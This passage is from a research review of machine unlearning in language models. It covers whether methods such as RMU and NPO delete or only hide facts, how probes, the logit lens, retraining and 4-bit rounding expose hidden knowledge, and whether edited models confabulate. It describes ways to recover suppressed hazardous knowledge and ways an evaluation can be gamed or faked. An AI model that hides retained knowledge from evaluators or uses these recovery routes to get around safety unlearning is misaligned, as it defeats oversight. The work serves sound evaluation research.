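During this recovery, the weights moved almost entirely along the line on which unlearning had moved them. For a clause with four inputs, between 91% and 100% of the movement's length was along that line, whereas random drift would average about 42%. The researchers suggest that the clauses share features, so improving the network on the remaining clauses pulls those features back towards their original state.

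In these networks, the clause's structure survives gradient ascent. The study can't show how much of this carries over to a language model, and it leaves larger models to future work. A two-layer network that sorts inputs into true and false lacks the long chain of layers in which noise could build up, or an answer could form and then be suppressed.

### Why training tends to hide knowledge

Most unlearning methods specify what the model should output without specifying what it should store. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* describes gradient difference, a very common technique that combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. Both parts depend only on the probabilities the model gives to text. RMU trains the model to replace its activations with a meaningless signal, but this can leave the weights that stored the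 information unchanged.

Training can therefore produce something like Yang and Yeung's cheat, which left every fact in the model and only lowered the scores of the forgotten answers. If training made a neuron in a late layer lower Shanghai's score whenever the text mentions Zhu, the loss could be exactly the same as if it had removed the link between Zhu and Shanghai, so the objective doesn't favor deletion.

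*Hidden, Not Deleted* contains a version of this that can be solved exactly. If B's true strength is t and the network reports y, the part of the loss that concerns B is

(y − t)²/16 + y².

The first term rewards accurate output for B, and the second penalises any output for B. Their sum is lowest at y = t/17, which a network can reach by outputting B at one-seventeenth of its proper strength. It would then still distinguish inputs with B from those without it as well as before. In practice, training often overshot this minimum and pushed the output to zero.

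Deletion is also more likely than suppression to harm what the model should keep. In the same networks, removing B's direction from the internal numbers more than doubled the error on A, from 0.020 to 0.046, because A lies on the same line. Suppressing B at the output left A's error unchanged. Shone and Dunlap found a similar overlap in a language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where one neuron contributes "John" for questions about both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. A developer who deletes that neuron to remove cybersecurity knowledge may damage the model's knowledge of the Bible. Training on a retain set penalises such damage, so it favours changes that take effect only on cybersecurity text.

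Finally, unlearning makes small adjustments to a trained model until the score is low enough, and it doesn't have to reorganise the weights to do so. *Bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning* argues that a capability is a consequence of everything the network has learned, rather than a separate module, so removing it would mean rebuilding much of that structure. On this view, any method that doesn't rebuild it only suppresses behaviour. The tiny weight changes that Kodama and colleagues measured after gradient ascent fit this account well.

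*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR)* (2025) goes further and states that methods relying solely on backpropagation, the standard way of working out how to adjust weights, only deactivate capabilities. That is too strong as a general rule, because Samanta and colleagues weakened B's signal almost to nothing with ordinary training when the encoder could change. Their network is tiny, but the result shows that although these methods tend to hide information, they don't have to.

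The way developers test unlearning also favors methods that disrupt a model's answers over methods that remove what it learned. Developers train a model to forget a particular collection of cybersecurity texts, then judge it by its score on WMDP-cyber, where random guessing gets about 25%. But a model can learn much of what the questions cover from other sources, so even after perfect removal of the collection's influence, it would presumably score well above 25%. A trigger that disrupts the model's answer to every cybersecurity question can bring the score down that far, so a developer who picks the method with the lowest score is likely to pick the trigger.

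Shone and Dunlap similarly think that a method that really deleted the dangerous information might do badly on today's tests. They also think a trained model may be unable to completely forget cybersecurity knowledge that isn't in the forget set. They suggest separating such knowledge from the rest during training, which is also the idea behind Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*.

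## Tests that separate removal from hiding

A test of removal can miss a fact that is still in the model, and a correct guess can make a missing fact look present. Nobody knows which facts remain in an ordinary unlearned model, so testers can't tell how often either error happens. Kaleem avoided this problem by building models with known contents and running the common tests on them.

### Models with known contents

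Kaleem invented 156 people and gave each of them one fact, a birthplace drawn from twelve cities. The forget set held 48 people and the retain set 60. No model ever learned about the other 48, who served as a control group. Kaleem used two small models, GPT-2 Small with 124 million parameters and Qwen3-0.6B-Base with 596 million, and made three versions of each:

- A present model learned all the facts and never unlearned any.
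- An absent model is a never-taught model built from the same starting point.
- A suppressed model learned the facts and then went through NPO with its lower layers frozen.

Unlearning could change only the last layer in one suppressed version of the model, and only the top quarter of the layers in another. The frozen layers compute the same activations as before unlearning, so those activations still contain the forgotten birthplaces even if the model no longer states them.

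*OpenUnlearning* (2025) had already scored tests by how well they distinguished models trained on some knowledge from models trained without it, and *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) did the same for 13 tests of models that also handle images. But a test can pass that check and still fail on a model that has the knowledge but doesn't express it, which is the case Kaleem's suppressed models cover.

Each test gives every forgotten person a score, such as the log-probability of the right city. To compare two models, Kaleem used a statistic called AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Pick one person's score from the model under test and one person's score from the never-taught model, both at random. AUROC is the probability that the first is higher, with ties counting half:

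AUROC = P(s_model > s_absent) + ½ · P(s_model = s_absent).

At 0.5, the test can't distinguish the model from one that never learned the facts. At 1, all of the model's scores are higher than all of the never-taught model's scores, and at 0 they are all lower. By a rough calculation, comparing two equally ignorant models on only 48 people would usually give a value between 0.38 and 0.62 by chance. Kaleem's never-taught models, which differ only in their random seeds, mostly stayed between 0.44 and 0.56 when compared with each other.

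Training can also make a model fail by damaging its general abilities. Kaleem therefore used the version of each model from the earliest point in training where it answered at most 15% of the forget questions, kept at least 80% of its accuracy on the retain set, and still predicted ordinary text nearly as well as before.

### Other wordings and other languages

The easiest test is to reword the question, translate it or put it in a different context, which takes only a chat window. If the model then gives Zhu's birthplace more often than a model that was never taught it would, the fact is still in the weights, because the question didn't contain it.

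Failing to get an answer is much weaker evidence. Kaleem's suppressed models answered the forgotten questions about as rarely as the never-taught ones did, with an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.55, or 0.51 to 0.58 for wordings not used in training. Yet the birthplaces were certainly still present a few layers below the output. Rewording the questions is still worthwhile, since Yang and Yeung found leftover knowledge that way, but a model can pass this test with every fact intact.

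Persistent questioning may uncover more. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) tried it on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on TOFU's biographies of invented authors. They applied four unlearning methods and first scored the results on Forget Quality, TOFU's main measure. Forget Quality is the p-value of a test that compares the unlearned model with one never trained on the biographies to be forgotten. A value near 1 means the test found no difference. SimNPO scored 0.999, NPO 0.919 and RMU 0.765.

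A second language model then generated prompts for 40 questions about the facts targeted for unlearning, using eight kinds of framing, and rewrote the prompts that failed to draw out the answer. A third model classified 72.8% of replies as revealing the answer after NPO, 74.7% after SimNPO and 84.3% after RMU, compared with 87.5% before any unlearning.

The high benchmark scores and the high recovery rates are compatible because they measure different things. Forget Quality depends on the probabilities the model assigns to prepared right and wrong answers, while the recovery rate depends on what the model writes. The statistical test can also easily miss a difference with only 40 questions.

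The recovery rates are hard to interpret, however, because Gupta and colleagues didn't ask the same questions of a model that had never been taught the biographies, and such a model would not have scored zero. One reply gave an author's parents as an architect and a journalist. The judge counted it as a leak, although the parents in the biography are a florist and a game developer. The judge agreed with a human grader on seven of ten replies. Some answers are also easy to guess, including the paper's main example of a recovered fact, that an author named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City. But another reply correctly named his literary prize, the Prix Goncourt, which a model without the biography would be unlikely to guess. So some of the knowledge survived, but it is unclear how much.

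Gupta and colleagues also asked their questions in seven other languages, and only 2.95% of the replies counted as leaks. For this experiment, they measured how many words each reply shared with the reference answer. If the reference answers were in English, a correct reply in Hindi or Arabic would share almost no words with them, which may be why both languages scored zero.

Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, used parallel versions of TOFU in five languages. They made Llama 3 unlearn a tenth of its fictitious authors in English, and counted a Forget Quality above 0.1 as a pass. The model passed in English (0.257), Spanish (0.197), Italian (0.249) and Hindi written in Latin letters (0.174), but failed in Hindi's own script (0.040). After unlearning in Hindi instead, the model passed only in Hindi's own script, and its English score was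 0.002.

The Hindi score was below 10⁻¹⁶ before unlearning, so unlearning in English clearly affected Hindi too, and 0.040 is a near miss. A failing score also doesn't prove that the model remembers, because the test picks up any difference from a never-taught model. Gradient ascent, for example, left Llama 3 useless and scored about 10⁻²². Lizzo and Heck found more direct evidence by changing the weights. Removing a component that the languages share made the model forget in all of them, while removing one specific to a single language mainly affected that language. A developer who tests only in English could therefore miss what the model can still say in Hindi.

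### The probability of the answer

A tester who can see output probabilities can compare the log-probability a model gives the right answer with the one a never-taught model gives it. This can reveal both leftover knowledge (a higher log-probability) and over-suppression (a lower one). Kaleem's suppressed models and the other unlearned models all over-suppressed the answers, with AUROCs between 0.10 and 0.17.

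Kaleem's results for Qwen3 after NPO show that such a figure can combine a general effect with one specific to the forgotten people. They come from the run that least harmed the model's general ability to predict text. Neither the unlearned model nor the never-taught one had learned anything about the 48 control people, but the unlearned model gave their assigned cities a log-probability 10.0 nats lower than the never-taught model did. NPO had therefore made the assigned cities less likely even for people it did not target. For the forgotten people, the gap was 13.2 nats larger (95% interval 7.2 to 18.8), and only this additional difference is specific to them.

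The total is 10.0 + 13.2 = 23.2 nats. Since e^23.2 is about 12 billion, the unlearned model gave the right city a probability about 12 billion times lower than the never-taught model did, on a geometric average. General damage accounts for a factor of e^10.0, or about 22,000. Without control people, a tester would have attributed the whole drop to the forgotten facts.

NPO may have lowered the probabilities of all twelve cities for a forgotten person, not just the right one, so an unusually low probability isn't enough to identify the birthplace. To check this, a tester has to rank the cities by probability for each person and see whether the right one tends to come last.

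The never-taught Qwen3 model also shows why even odds shouldn't be the target. It didn't know the right city, but it put most of its probability on other answers instead of spreading it evenly. Its log-probability for the right city averaged −11.4 nats, compared with −2.5 for an even spread over twelve cities.

A developer can also fake a match with the reference, as Yang and Yeung showed, so the tester needs access to the model itself.

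### Reading the activations

If a linear probe names the right city for many people outside its training data, the activations contain those birthplaces. Kaleem divided the people into four groups and scored each person with probes trained on the other groups. On the suppressed models, the AUROC at the last layer was 0.81 to 0.89. That layer is the informative one because unlearning changed it. The activations at the frozen layers are identical to the present model's, so a probe that works on one model there must work on the other.

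After ordinary unlearning, the probes found almost nothing. They predicted the right city for 10% of the forgotten people after RMU on Qwen3, the same as in the never-taught model, and for 11–17% after NPO. The weights may still hold the facts, because a probe detects only what the model computes for the input text, and only if a linear classifier can separate it. If noise obscures the information about Zhu's birthplace before it reaches the probe's layer, the probe will miss it.

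The logit lens applies the model's own output step to the activations at an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers. This gives a probability for Shanghai at every depth. The lens requires no training, so it can only get the birthplace from the model itself. In the suppressed models, the probability of the right city matched the present model's exactly up to the last frozen layer and disappeared above it. The peak probability in the middle layers separated suppressed from never-taught models with an AUROC of 0.88 to 1.00.

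A peak like this shows that the model computes the answer and then drops it. Without a peak, the model may still carry the answer in a form that the output step can't read. NPO on Qwen3 lowered the peak below the never-taught level, to an AUROC of 0.32 to 0.42. A test that only looked for leftover knowledge would have passed these models, even though they differ from a never-taught model. RMU left a partial trace, with an AUROC of 0.76.

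How far activations move isn't evidence of what they still contain. An earlier, unpublished version of Kaleem's study required activations to move at least 1.5 times as far for forgotten people as for control people. Kaleem tested this rule on LEACE, which provably erases every linear trace of a concept. The rule rejected LEACE at every layer of GPT-2, and on Qwen3 it accepted a suppressed model.

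### Retraining on other facts

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, defined removal by asking whether the weights still depend on the answer. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, a model that has truly lost the date should end up with the same weights, apart from the randomness of training. Let Y be the answer, θ the weights after the original training and U the unlearning procedure. Removal then means

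I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is the mutual information, or how much one quantity reveals about the other. The definition applies only to answers that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

Nobody can calculate how much information about the forgotten facts remains in a real language model's weights, so Deeb and Roger estimate it by retraining. They split the facts at random into two parts, T and V, retrain the unlearned model on T and ask it about V. The facts must be independent of each other, like the birth years of strangers, so that training on T can undo a general tendency not to answer, but can't teach the model the facts in V. If the model then answers many of the questions about V correctly, those facts were still in its weights after unlearning.

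They tried this on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, using three sets of facts from its original training: years of 20th-century events, exam questions, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. Each time, they retrained the unlearned model on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others. They then divided its accuracy on those 157 by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. This ratio was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods they tested (gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers). Stronger unlearning didn't help much. When they turned RMU up until accuracy on material the model should have kept fell to 25%, retraining still brought accuracy on the forgotten years back to a high level.

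The 88% somewhat overstates how much knowledge returned, because guessing among four options already gives 25%. If the original model scored 80%, for example, the unlearned model would have scored 88% of that, or about 70%. Those scores are 55 and 45 points above chance, so roughly 83% of the knowledge returned.

Deeb and Roger later corrected their result on a fourth data set of random birth years for invented people. They had first trained the model on these, since it couldn't have known them. The original version of the paper reported that retraining recovered these facts as well. After a reviewer asked about duplicate names, they found that some appeared several times with different birthdays. After they removed the duplicates, the recovery rate was under 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, not much better than guessing. The rate for RMU was still high. The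 results for the other three data sets didn't change.

Some researchers suspect that facts added in a short extra round of training are more superficial and so easier to undo. Kaleem, Gupta and colleagues, and Lizzo and Heck all used invented facts added this way, so their results may understate how much real knowledge survives unlearning.

Even the low recovery on birthdays doesn't prove removal. Deeb and Roger point out that a model could hide each fact in a separate part of the network, so that unblocking the facts in T wouldn't unblock those in V. They built a difficult case to challenge the test. They taught a model birthdays by training only the lower half of its layers, then had it unlearn some of them by training only the upper half. The retain set contained other people's birthdays, so the model had to hide the facts person by person. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35%,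 and retraining quickly brought it back to 83%. The test can therefore detect at least some hiding of this kind.

### Rounding the weights

Developers often compress a model by rounding its weights, for instance to 4 bits each, which allows only 16 values. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that this rounding alone can restore forgotten knowledge. Unlearning tends to move the weights very little, so the old and new values of a weight often round to the same number. For example, if the allowed values are 0.1 apart, a weight that unlearning moved from 0.31 to 0.29 rounds to 0.3, just as it would have before.

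The same thing happens with TOFU's invented authors. In an informal replication with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, gradient difference lowered the average probability of the right answer from 0.99 to 0.03, compared with 0.10 for a model that was never taught the facts. Rounding the unlearned model's weights to 4 bits raised the probability to 0.67. The same rounding raised it from 0.07 to 0.65 for RMU, but only from 0.09 to 0.21 for SimNPO, which had changed the weights more. Rounding to 8 bits had almost no effect. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) likewise treats 4 bits as the hard case and 8 bits as close to full precision.

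If the facts come back after rounding, that is unusually clean evidence of hiding, because rounding adds no information about anybody. If they don't come back, they may still be hidden, because the developer may have changed the weights by more than the rounding step. For example, *KUDA* (2026) presents a method that withstands both 4-bit and 8-bit rounding, but this is weak evidence about whether its facts would return under retraining. Rounding can also make a model worse in general, which could mask a recovery. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) compared 20 measures on 150 unlearned models and found that scores on some measures, including one based on overlap with the reference text, dropped for many models after 4-bit rounding.

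### When the tests conflict

Kaleem's AUROC values against a model that was never taught the facts show how much results for the same models can vary between tests. The first column covers GPT-2 and Qwen3, while the other two cover only Qwen3.

| Test | Suppressed models | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the right city | 0.10–0.17 | 0.10–0.17 | 0.10–0.17 |
| Linear probe, last layer | 0.81–0.89 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.50 |
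| Logit lens, peak in the middle layers | 0.88–1.00 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.76 |
| Gain from retraining | 0.65–0.80 | 0.58–0.61 | 0.82 |

In the retraining test, Kaleem trained each model on half of the forgotten people and measured how much its accuracy rose on the other half. For RMU, the results clearly conflict with those from the probes. The probes suggest that the model never learned the facts, but it relearns them at least as readily as the suppressed models, which certainly had them. Deeb and Roger had similarly noted that probes do badly on RMU models even though people have got such models to answer.

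For NPO the evidence is weaker than Kaleem suggests. The values for retraining and for the last-layer probe are nearly the same, and both are within the range that chance could produce with 48 people. Kaleem's case for a conflict relies on a second scale, where a never-taught model is at 0 and a reference model that has the facts is at 1. On this scale NPO scores 0.70 to 0.84 for retraining, but only 0.01 to 0.11 for a probe three quarters of the way up the model. Kaleem warns that the retraining scale is unstable when its two ends are close together. This can happen because a model that has the facts already answers nearly every question and has little left to gain, and RMU scores 3.2 on the scale. The two NPO models on GPT-2 also relearned more readily than the never-taught model, at 0.69 and 0.61, which gives Kaleem's case some support. But Kaleem compared all of these models with a single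 never-taught one, so we don't know how much that comparison varies by chance.

Kaleem suggests that relearning may depend on the weights still being close to the ones that held the facts, even if the activations no longer carry a readable trace. A little training could then move the weights back. This fits the rounding results, in which a small shift in the weights was also enough to recover the facts.

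The study's small scale limits how far its results generalise. Both models are tiny by current standards, and each had to forget 48 one-word facts. The suppressed models all hide knowledge in the same way, leaving the lower part of the network unchanged, so the tests might miss knowledge hidden differently. Gradient difference never reached the required level of forgetting without causing too much damage. Kaleem relaxed the limit on damage after the first run. Without that change, only one NPO seed on Qwen3 would have qualified.

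### Whether the test supplied the fact

Retraining a model to test for hidden knowledge could instead teach it the fact again. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) raise this problem in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, showing that some tests add substantial new information to the model. They also found that many evaluations rely on spurious correlations, and concluded that current tests can both overstate and understate how well unlearning worked. They propose, among other principles, that tests add as little information as possible.

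The objection is strongest for facts that can be inferred from other facts. Suppose a developer could remove everything about a series of novels from a model. The model would still retain general knowledge about boarding schools, wizards and how such plots usually go. After retraining on a few chapters, it might infer much of the rest, and a tester would wrongly conclude that the novels had never been removed.

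Deeb and Roger split the data into independent facts so that retraining on some would not teach the model the others. To check this, they gave the same retraining to a model that had never seen the invented birthdays. It got at most 31.2% of the held-out birthdays right, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Retraining had therefore supplied almost none of the answers, so an accuracy of 83% must have come from information already in the weights.

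To control for the general effect of retraining, Kaleem trained a second copy of each model on text about people whom none of the models had been taught about. The control text has to have the same form as the text used in the main test. On TOFU, *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that harmless text sharing only the sentence structure of the forgotten facts restored more of the forgotten words than harmless text on the same topic. In one case, after gradient ascent, the text on the same topic restored none of them. Retraining seems to lift a block on a type of sentence, so a control that used a different type could make an unlearned model seem to remember unusually well.

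An unlearned model sometimes recovers less than a model that was never taught the material. *UNO* (2025) retrained image generators on 20 examples of what they had forgotten. All the unlearned models recovered less on handwritten digits than a model trained from scratch without the forgotten digit, but more than the equivalent control on photographs of celebrities. Without the control, any recovery on the digits could have been mistaken for retained knowledge.

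A tester using a probe should keep the tested person out of the probe's training data and also train the same kind of probe on a never-taught model. Even that model might represent some names in ways that happen to correlate with a city. Kaleem's probe got 10% right on the never-taught model, so an unlearned model's accuracy should be compared with that figure.

Independent facts aren't always available. Deeb and Roger say their method can't test whether a model has lost a capability such as programming, because it is hard to divide a capability into parts that don't help with one another. Theorems have the same problem. If a model retrained on some lemmas then produces the theorem they support, it may have remembered the theorem or worked it out from the lemmas.

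### What a claim of removal has to report

A developer who claims to have removed facts should first say whether the method is supposed to delete the information or only make it harder to access, as Deeb and Roger ask researchers to do. Lizzo and Heck want the developer to list the ways of recovering the facts they have tested, such as paraphrases, translations or retraining. The type of fact also matters, because facts from the original training seem harder to remove than invented ones added later.

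The report then needs the results of every test on several models that were never taught the fact, or on the closest practical substitute. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, retrained an image classifier ten times without the forgotten class to see how much models that never learned it differ from one another. One unlearned classifier recognised 0% of the forgotten images, the same as a retrained one. But its internal representations scored only 0.52 for similarity to those of the retrained models, while another retrained model scored 0.80. Yong and colleagues treat a result outside the range of the retrained models as evidence of incomplete forgetting, but they don't treat a result inside it as proof that forgetting is complete.

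Reports should give log-probabilities with their sign, so that readers can see over-suppression as well as remaining traces of the fact. They should also give the values for control people, so that readers can see general damage. Kaleem recommends adding at least one test of the activations and one of recovery. The RMU result shows why a developer shouldn't stop as soon as a probe does no better than chance.

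Researchers have to run all the same tests on the original model, partly to catch mistakes. In an early version of Kaleem's study, an error in the code that padded short prompts gave GPT-2 the wrong word positions. The original model then scored only 38% on the forget facts. After Kaleem fixed the error, it scored 100%. In a test of an unlearned model, the same error would have looked like successful forgetting.

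For a batch of 200 people, a well-supported claim might have three parts. First, the right city's log-probability lies within the range of ten models that were never taught these birthplaces, for every wording and language tested. Second, probes do no better than they do on those ten models. Third, retraining on 100 of the people improves answers about the other 100 no more than it does in a never-taught model. The developer can't make such a claim if Zhu alone asks for deletion, because a single birthplace can't be divided into a part for retraining and a part for testing, and one person's log-probability can differ by several nats between equally ignorant models. The best available evidence would be Zhu's own results together with the method's success on a batch of similar people.

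## Whether the edited model registers that it does not know

Suppose an edit really has removed Zhu's birthplace from a model. When a user asks for it, the model might answer "I don't know" or "Cairo". The second answer is a confabulation, which is a fluent, confident and false answer given where knowledge is missing. A model that confabulates may be ignorant of the birthplace, but nothing in its behaviour reflects that ignorance, so it isn't uncertain in the sense that the full claim about edited models requires.

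### Where a model's confidence comes from

A model can signal that it lacks knowledge by spreading its probability over many answers, saying that it doesn't know, or declining to answer when mistakes could have serious consequences. Its activations may also contain a signal that doesn't appear in its text. In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of that internal signal. They had a model answer each question 32 times, then trained a linear classifier to predict the share of correct answers from the model's last-layer activations. If the model gets a question right 47% of the time, the classifier should output 0.47.

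They then damaged the model and checked whether accuracy and the classifier's reading changed together. In one experiment, they blanked out the subject of a question, such as "Google Street View", and restored the original activations one place at a time. They expected each restoration to bring back the same share of the lost confidence as of the right answer's lost probability. This rule explained more than 60% of the variation in most cases. In another experiment, they switched off one attention or feed-forward layer at a time. Across eight models and five sets of questions, the layers that mattered most for accuracy also tended to matter most for confidence, more than chance would explain in 36 of 38 combinations. This relationship was weaker than in the first experiment, explaining a median of 33% of the variation.

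Teplica and colleagues conclude that a model's confidence arises largely in the same parts of the network as its answers, but this doesn't show that deleting a single fact would lower the model's confidence. They switched off whole layers, and one layer can contain both Zhu's birthplace and a signal that Zhu's name is familiar. An edit could remove the birthplace and leave the signal. Severe damage also sometimes raised the measured confidence without improving the answers, so losing knowledge need not lower confidence.

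### Familiar names

Anthropic's chat model Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to have a separate check for familiarity. It has features, which are patterns of activation with a recognisable meaning, that make it reply that it can't answer. These are active by default whenever a user asks something, and features for familiar people and topics switch them off. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked the same about Michael Batkin, an unknown name, it apologises and replies that it has no record of him. Artificially activating the "known answer" features makes it name a seemingly random sport for Batkin.

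A familiar name can lead the model to give a wrong answer even without any intervention. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he didn't write. The features for a known name were weakly active, and suppressing them made the model decline to answer. The mechanism is only partly understood, since the interventions had to be strong and activating the "unknown name" features alone didn't make the model refuse the question about Jordan.

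Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found similar signals in Google's Gemma 2 models and in Llama 3.1. They counted a player, film, city or song as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. One direction in the activations responded almost only to known names, and another almost only to unknown ones, including the misspelled "Michael Joordan". Strengthening the "unknown" direction made the smaller Gemma model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and also decline to say where LeBron James was born. Removing that direction from the weights cut refusals sharply. Strengthening the "known" direction made the model give a date of birth for an invented baseball player.

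The "unknown" direction also weakened the attention heads that normally retrieve facts about a name. A model that treats a name as unfamiliar may therefore fail to retrieve a fact that is still in its weights, and then output "I don't know."

### Errors that look like knowledge

A signal that tracks whether a model is recalling something doesn't necessarily show whether its answer is true. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, give the example of a model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago. The model has learned a strong link between Obama and Chicago, and it wrongly uses that link to answer a question about his birthplace.

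Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors of two models by blocking the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt. They called an error associated with the subject if this changed the output more than it did, on average, for correct answers. Llama 3 8B made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones on about 12,300 questions. Methods for detecting errors, including classifiers trained on activations, distinguished unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, but the range for associated errors was only 0.48 to 0.69, where 0.5 is chance. The sorting rule guarantees some resemblance between associated errors and correct answers, but the researchers found the same resemblance when they disturbed other parts of the computation.

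They also trained the model to decline questions that it got wrong. This worked on 82% of new questions when the errors were unassociated, but on only 33% when they were associated. Training on unassociated errors also made the model decline 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

Associated errors made up 14% of all answers about the most popular subjects and 1% of those about the least popular. A model is therefore more likely to make an error that doesn't show in its activations after losing one fact about a celebrity than after losing one about a private person like Zhu.

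### What removing a fact should do

These mechanisms suggest that if an edit removes Zhu's birthplace but leaves the rest of the biography, the name will stay familiar to the chat model and suppress its default refusal. The model will then have to name a city, and it may well say Beijing if the remaining biography includes Zhu's studies there. If the edit also removes whatever makes the name familiar, the model should refuse to answer, as it does for Michael Batkin.

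| | Name still seems familiar | Name seems unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Birthplace gone | Confabulation | "I don't know" |
| Birthplace still stored | "Shanghai", unless something else blocks it | "I don't know", because the name no longer triggers recall |

An edit can make a model answer "I don't know" by changing only the familiarity signal, so that answer doesn't prove the fact was removed. Unlearning may also affect how a model uses the words of a question. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when a model forgets a fact, it stops focusing on the words that mattered before, such as "Scotland". The paper leaves open whether the fact has been erased.

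The predictions apply only to models trained to decline questions. Before chat training, a language model continues the text it is given, so it will complete "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with a sport. Kaleem used GPT-2 and a base version of Qwen3, so it would mean little if those models failed to decline.

### Harry Potter, British actor

In the best-known example of confabulation after unlearning, Eldan and Russinovich (2023, *Who's Harry Potter?*) tried to make Llama 2 7B forget the Harry Potter novels. When asked who Harry Potter is, the edited model called him "a British actor, writer, and director". It completed a sentence about his two best friends by naming a talking cat and a dragon.

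Eldan and Russinovich wanted to break the link between Harry Potter and magic without making the model forget the name. The edited model filled the gap with something plausible, as the table seems to predict, but they had trained it to do so. The result therefore can't show what a model does when a fact is simply missing. They replaced about 1,500 names and expressions from the books with generic ones, such as "Mystic Academy" for Hogwarts and "Tom" for Ron. They recorded how the original model would continue the altered text, then trained it to continue the real text in the same way. They also discouraged words that became more likely when they trained a copy of the model further on the books.

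The published probabilities for one prompt, "Harry Potter studies", don't suggest growing doubt either. Over 120 training steps, the probability of "magic" fell from 0.22 to zero, while that of "the" rose from 0.09 to 0.57. The most likely next word therefore had a higher probability than any word had before training, though many different continuations could follow "the".

An edited model can confabulate about a fact it still stores. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) found that a model edited to forget Harry Potter still described him as a character in J.K. Rowling's novels when the questions were in Russian. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) provides less direct evidence. In ordinary models, facts with many strong connections to other facts are easier to recall, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. After editing with the Harry Potter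 method, the correlations were still 0.16 to 0.33, which fits the idea that the method overrides answers but leaves the routes to them in place.

Models that were never taught a fact are better evidence, because nobody trained them to give something else in its place. In *LUNAR*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) taught one copy of Llama 2 7B about contracts between invented companies, and taught another copy the same material without the contracts to be forgotten. When asked for the date of one of the omitted contracts, the second copy gave a date in 2002, but the correct date was in 1998. It had probably learned from the other contracts to answer such questions with a date. In an example from *Confess What You Know* (2026), the gold-standard model, which unlearned models are meant to resemble, answered a question about an invented author with meaningless repetition.

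These are single examples, but they show a conflict between making an edited model match one that was never taught the fact and making it admit ignorance. If the never-taught model confabulates, an edited model that matches it perfectly will too. A developer who wants the model to admit ignorance would then need to do more than remove the fact.

### What unlearned models do when asked

Few studies seem to have measured how often unlearned models admit ignorance. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) measured this for nine unlearning methods, testing Zephyr 7B and Llama 3 8B on the biology part of the WMDP benchmark. They counted how often a model declined to answer or expressed uncertainty, then asked again to see whether it kept to that reply. In a multiple-choice version, they added "I don't know" as a fifth option.

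| Model | Declines at first | Declines both times | Picks the "I don't know" option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.85% | 1.53% | 3.30% |
| After RMU | 1.36% | 0.19% | 8.79% |
| After RMU and training to say "I don't know" | 63.41% | 26.17% | 19.26% |
| After RMU and ReVa | 60.86% | 45.42% | 7.18% |

After RMU, the model was no more likely to decline to answer than when it knew the answers. When asked about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its heart risks, it invented a description. Dang and colleagues had found that RMU lowers a model's confidence in the tokens it produces, but low confidence evidently doesn't make a model say that it doesn't know.

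One reason may be that RMU pushes activations in a random direction. In a space with thousands of dimensions, such a direction is almost at right angles to any particular one, so RMU has no tendency to push activations towards "unfamiliar". It could still mask the signal for familiar topics. If the default refusal worked as it does in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model should then decline more often, but the noise may disrupt the refusal as well. Or these models may never have had a strong default to refuse, since the original models declined fewer than 2% of the questions.

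NPO seemed to do much better only because "I don't know" was the last of the five options. Models trained with it and other methods based on gradient ascent had learned to avoid the first four positions, so they often picked the last. When Gu and colleagues replaced "I don't know" with an irrelevant sentence about the weather in California, the models picked that about as often. When the researchers shuffled the options, the NPO model chose "I don't know" 19.24% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 17.65% of the time, both close to the 20% expected from picking at random. The models also put nearly all of their probability on a few tokens, often irrelevant ones, which is the opposite of what an uncertain model would do. In free text, the NPO model answered the question about Vioxx with repeated tokens.

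### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

Developers can also fine-tune a model to answer "I don't know" to questions about the forget set. Gu and colleagues tested one such method and found that the model often declined in conversation but still got many of the same questions right in multiple-choice form, so it was refusing to answer rather than forgetting. When they applied this training after RMU, the model declined 63% of the questions, but it kept to its reply only about 41% of the time when asked again.

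Shen and colleagues' method, LUNAR, changes the model's internal state instead of teaching it a phrase. They collect reference prompts that the original model already declines, and compute

r = (average activation on the reference prompts) − (average activation on the forget set)

at a chosen layer. They then train part of that layer so that activations on the forget set shift by r, while those on other text stay where they were. The edited Llama 2 answered the question about the contract by saying that it could not determine the date, and it named both companies. The method withstood rewording well, and rounding the weights to 4 bits brought back little. Subtracting r again didn't recover the answers. None of these attacks involves retraining the model on other forgotten facts, which is how Deeb and Roger exposed hidden knowledge.

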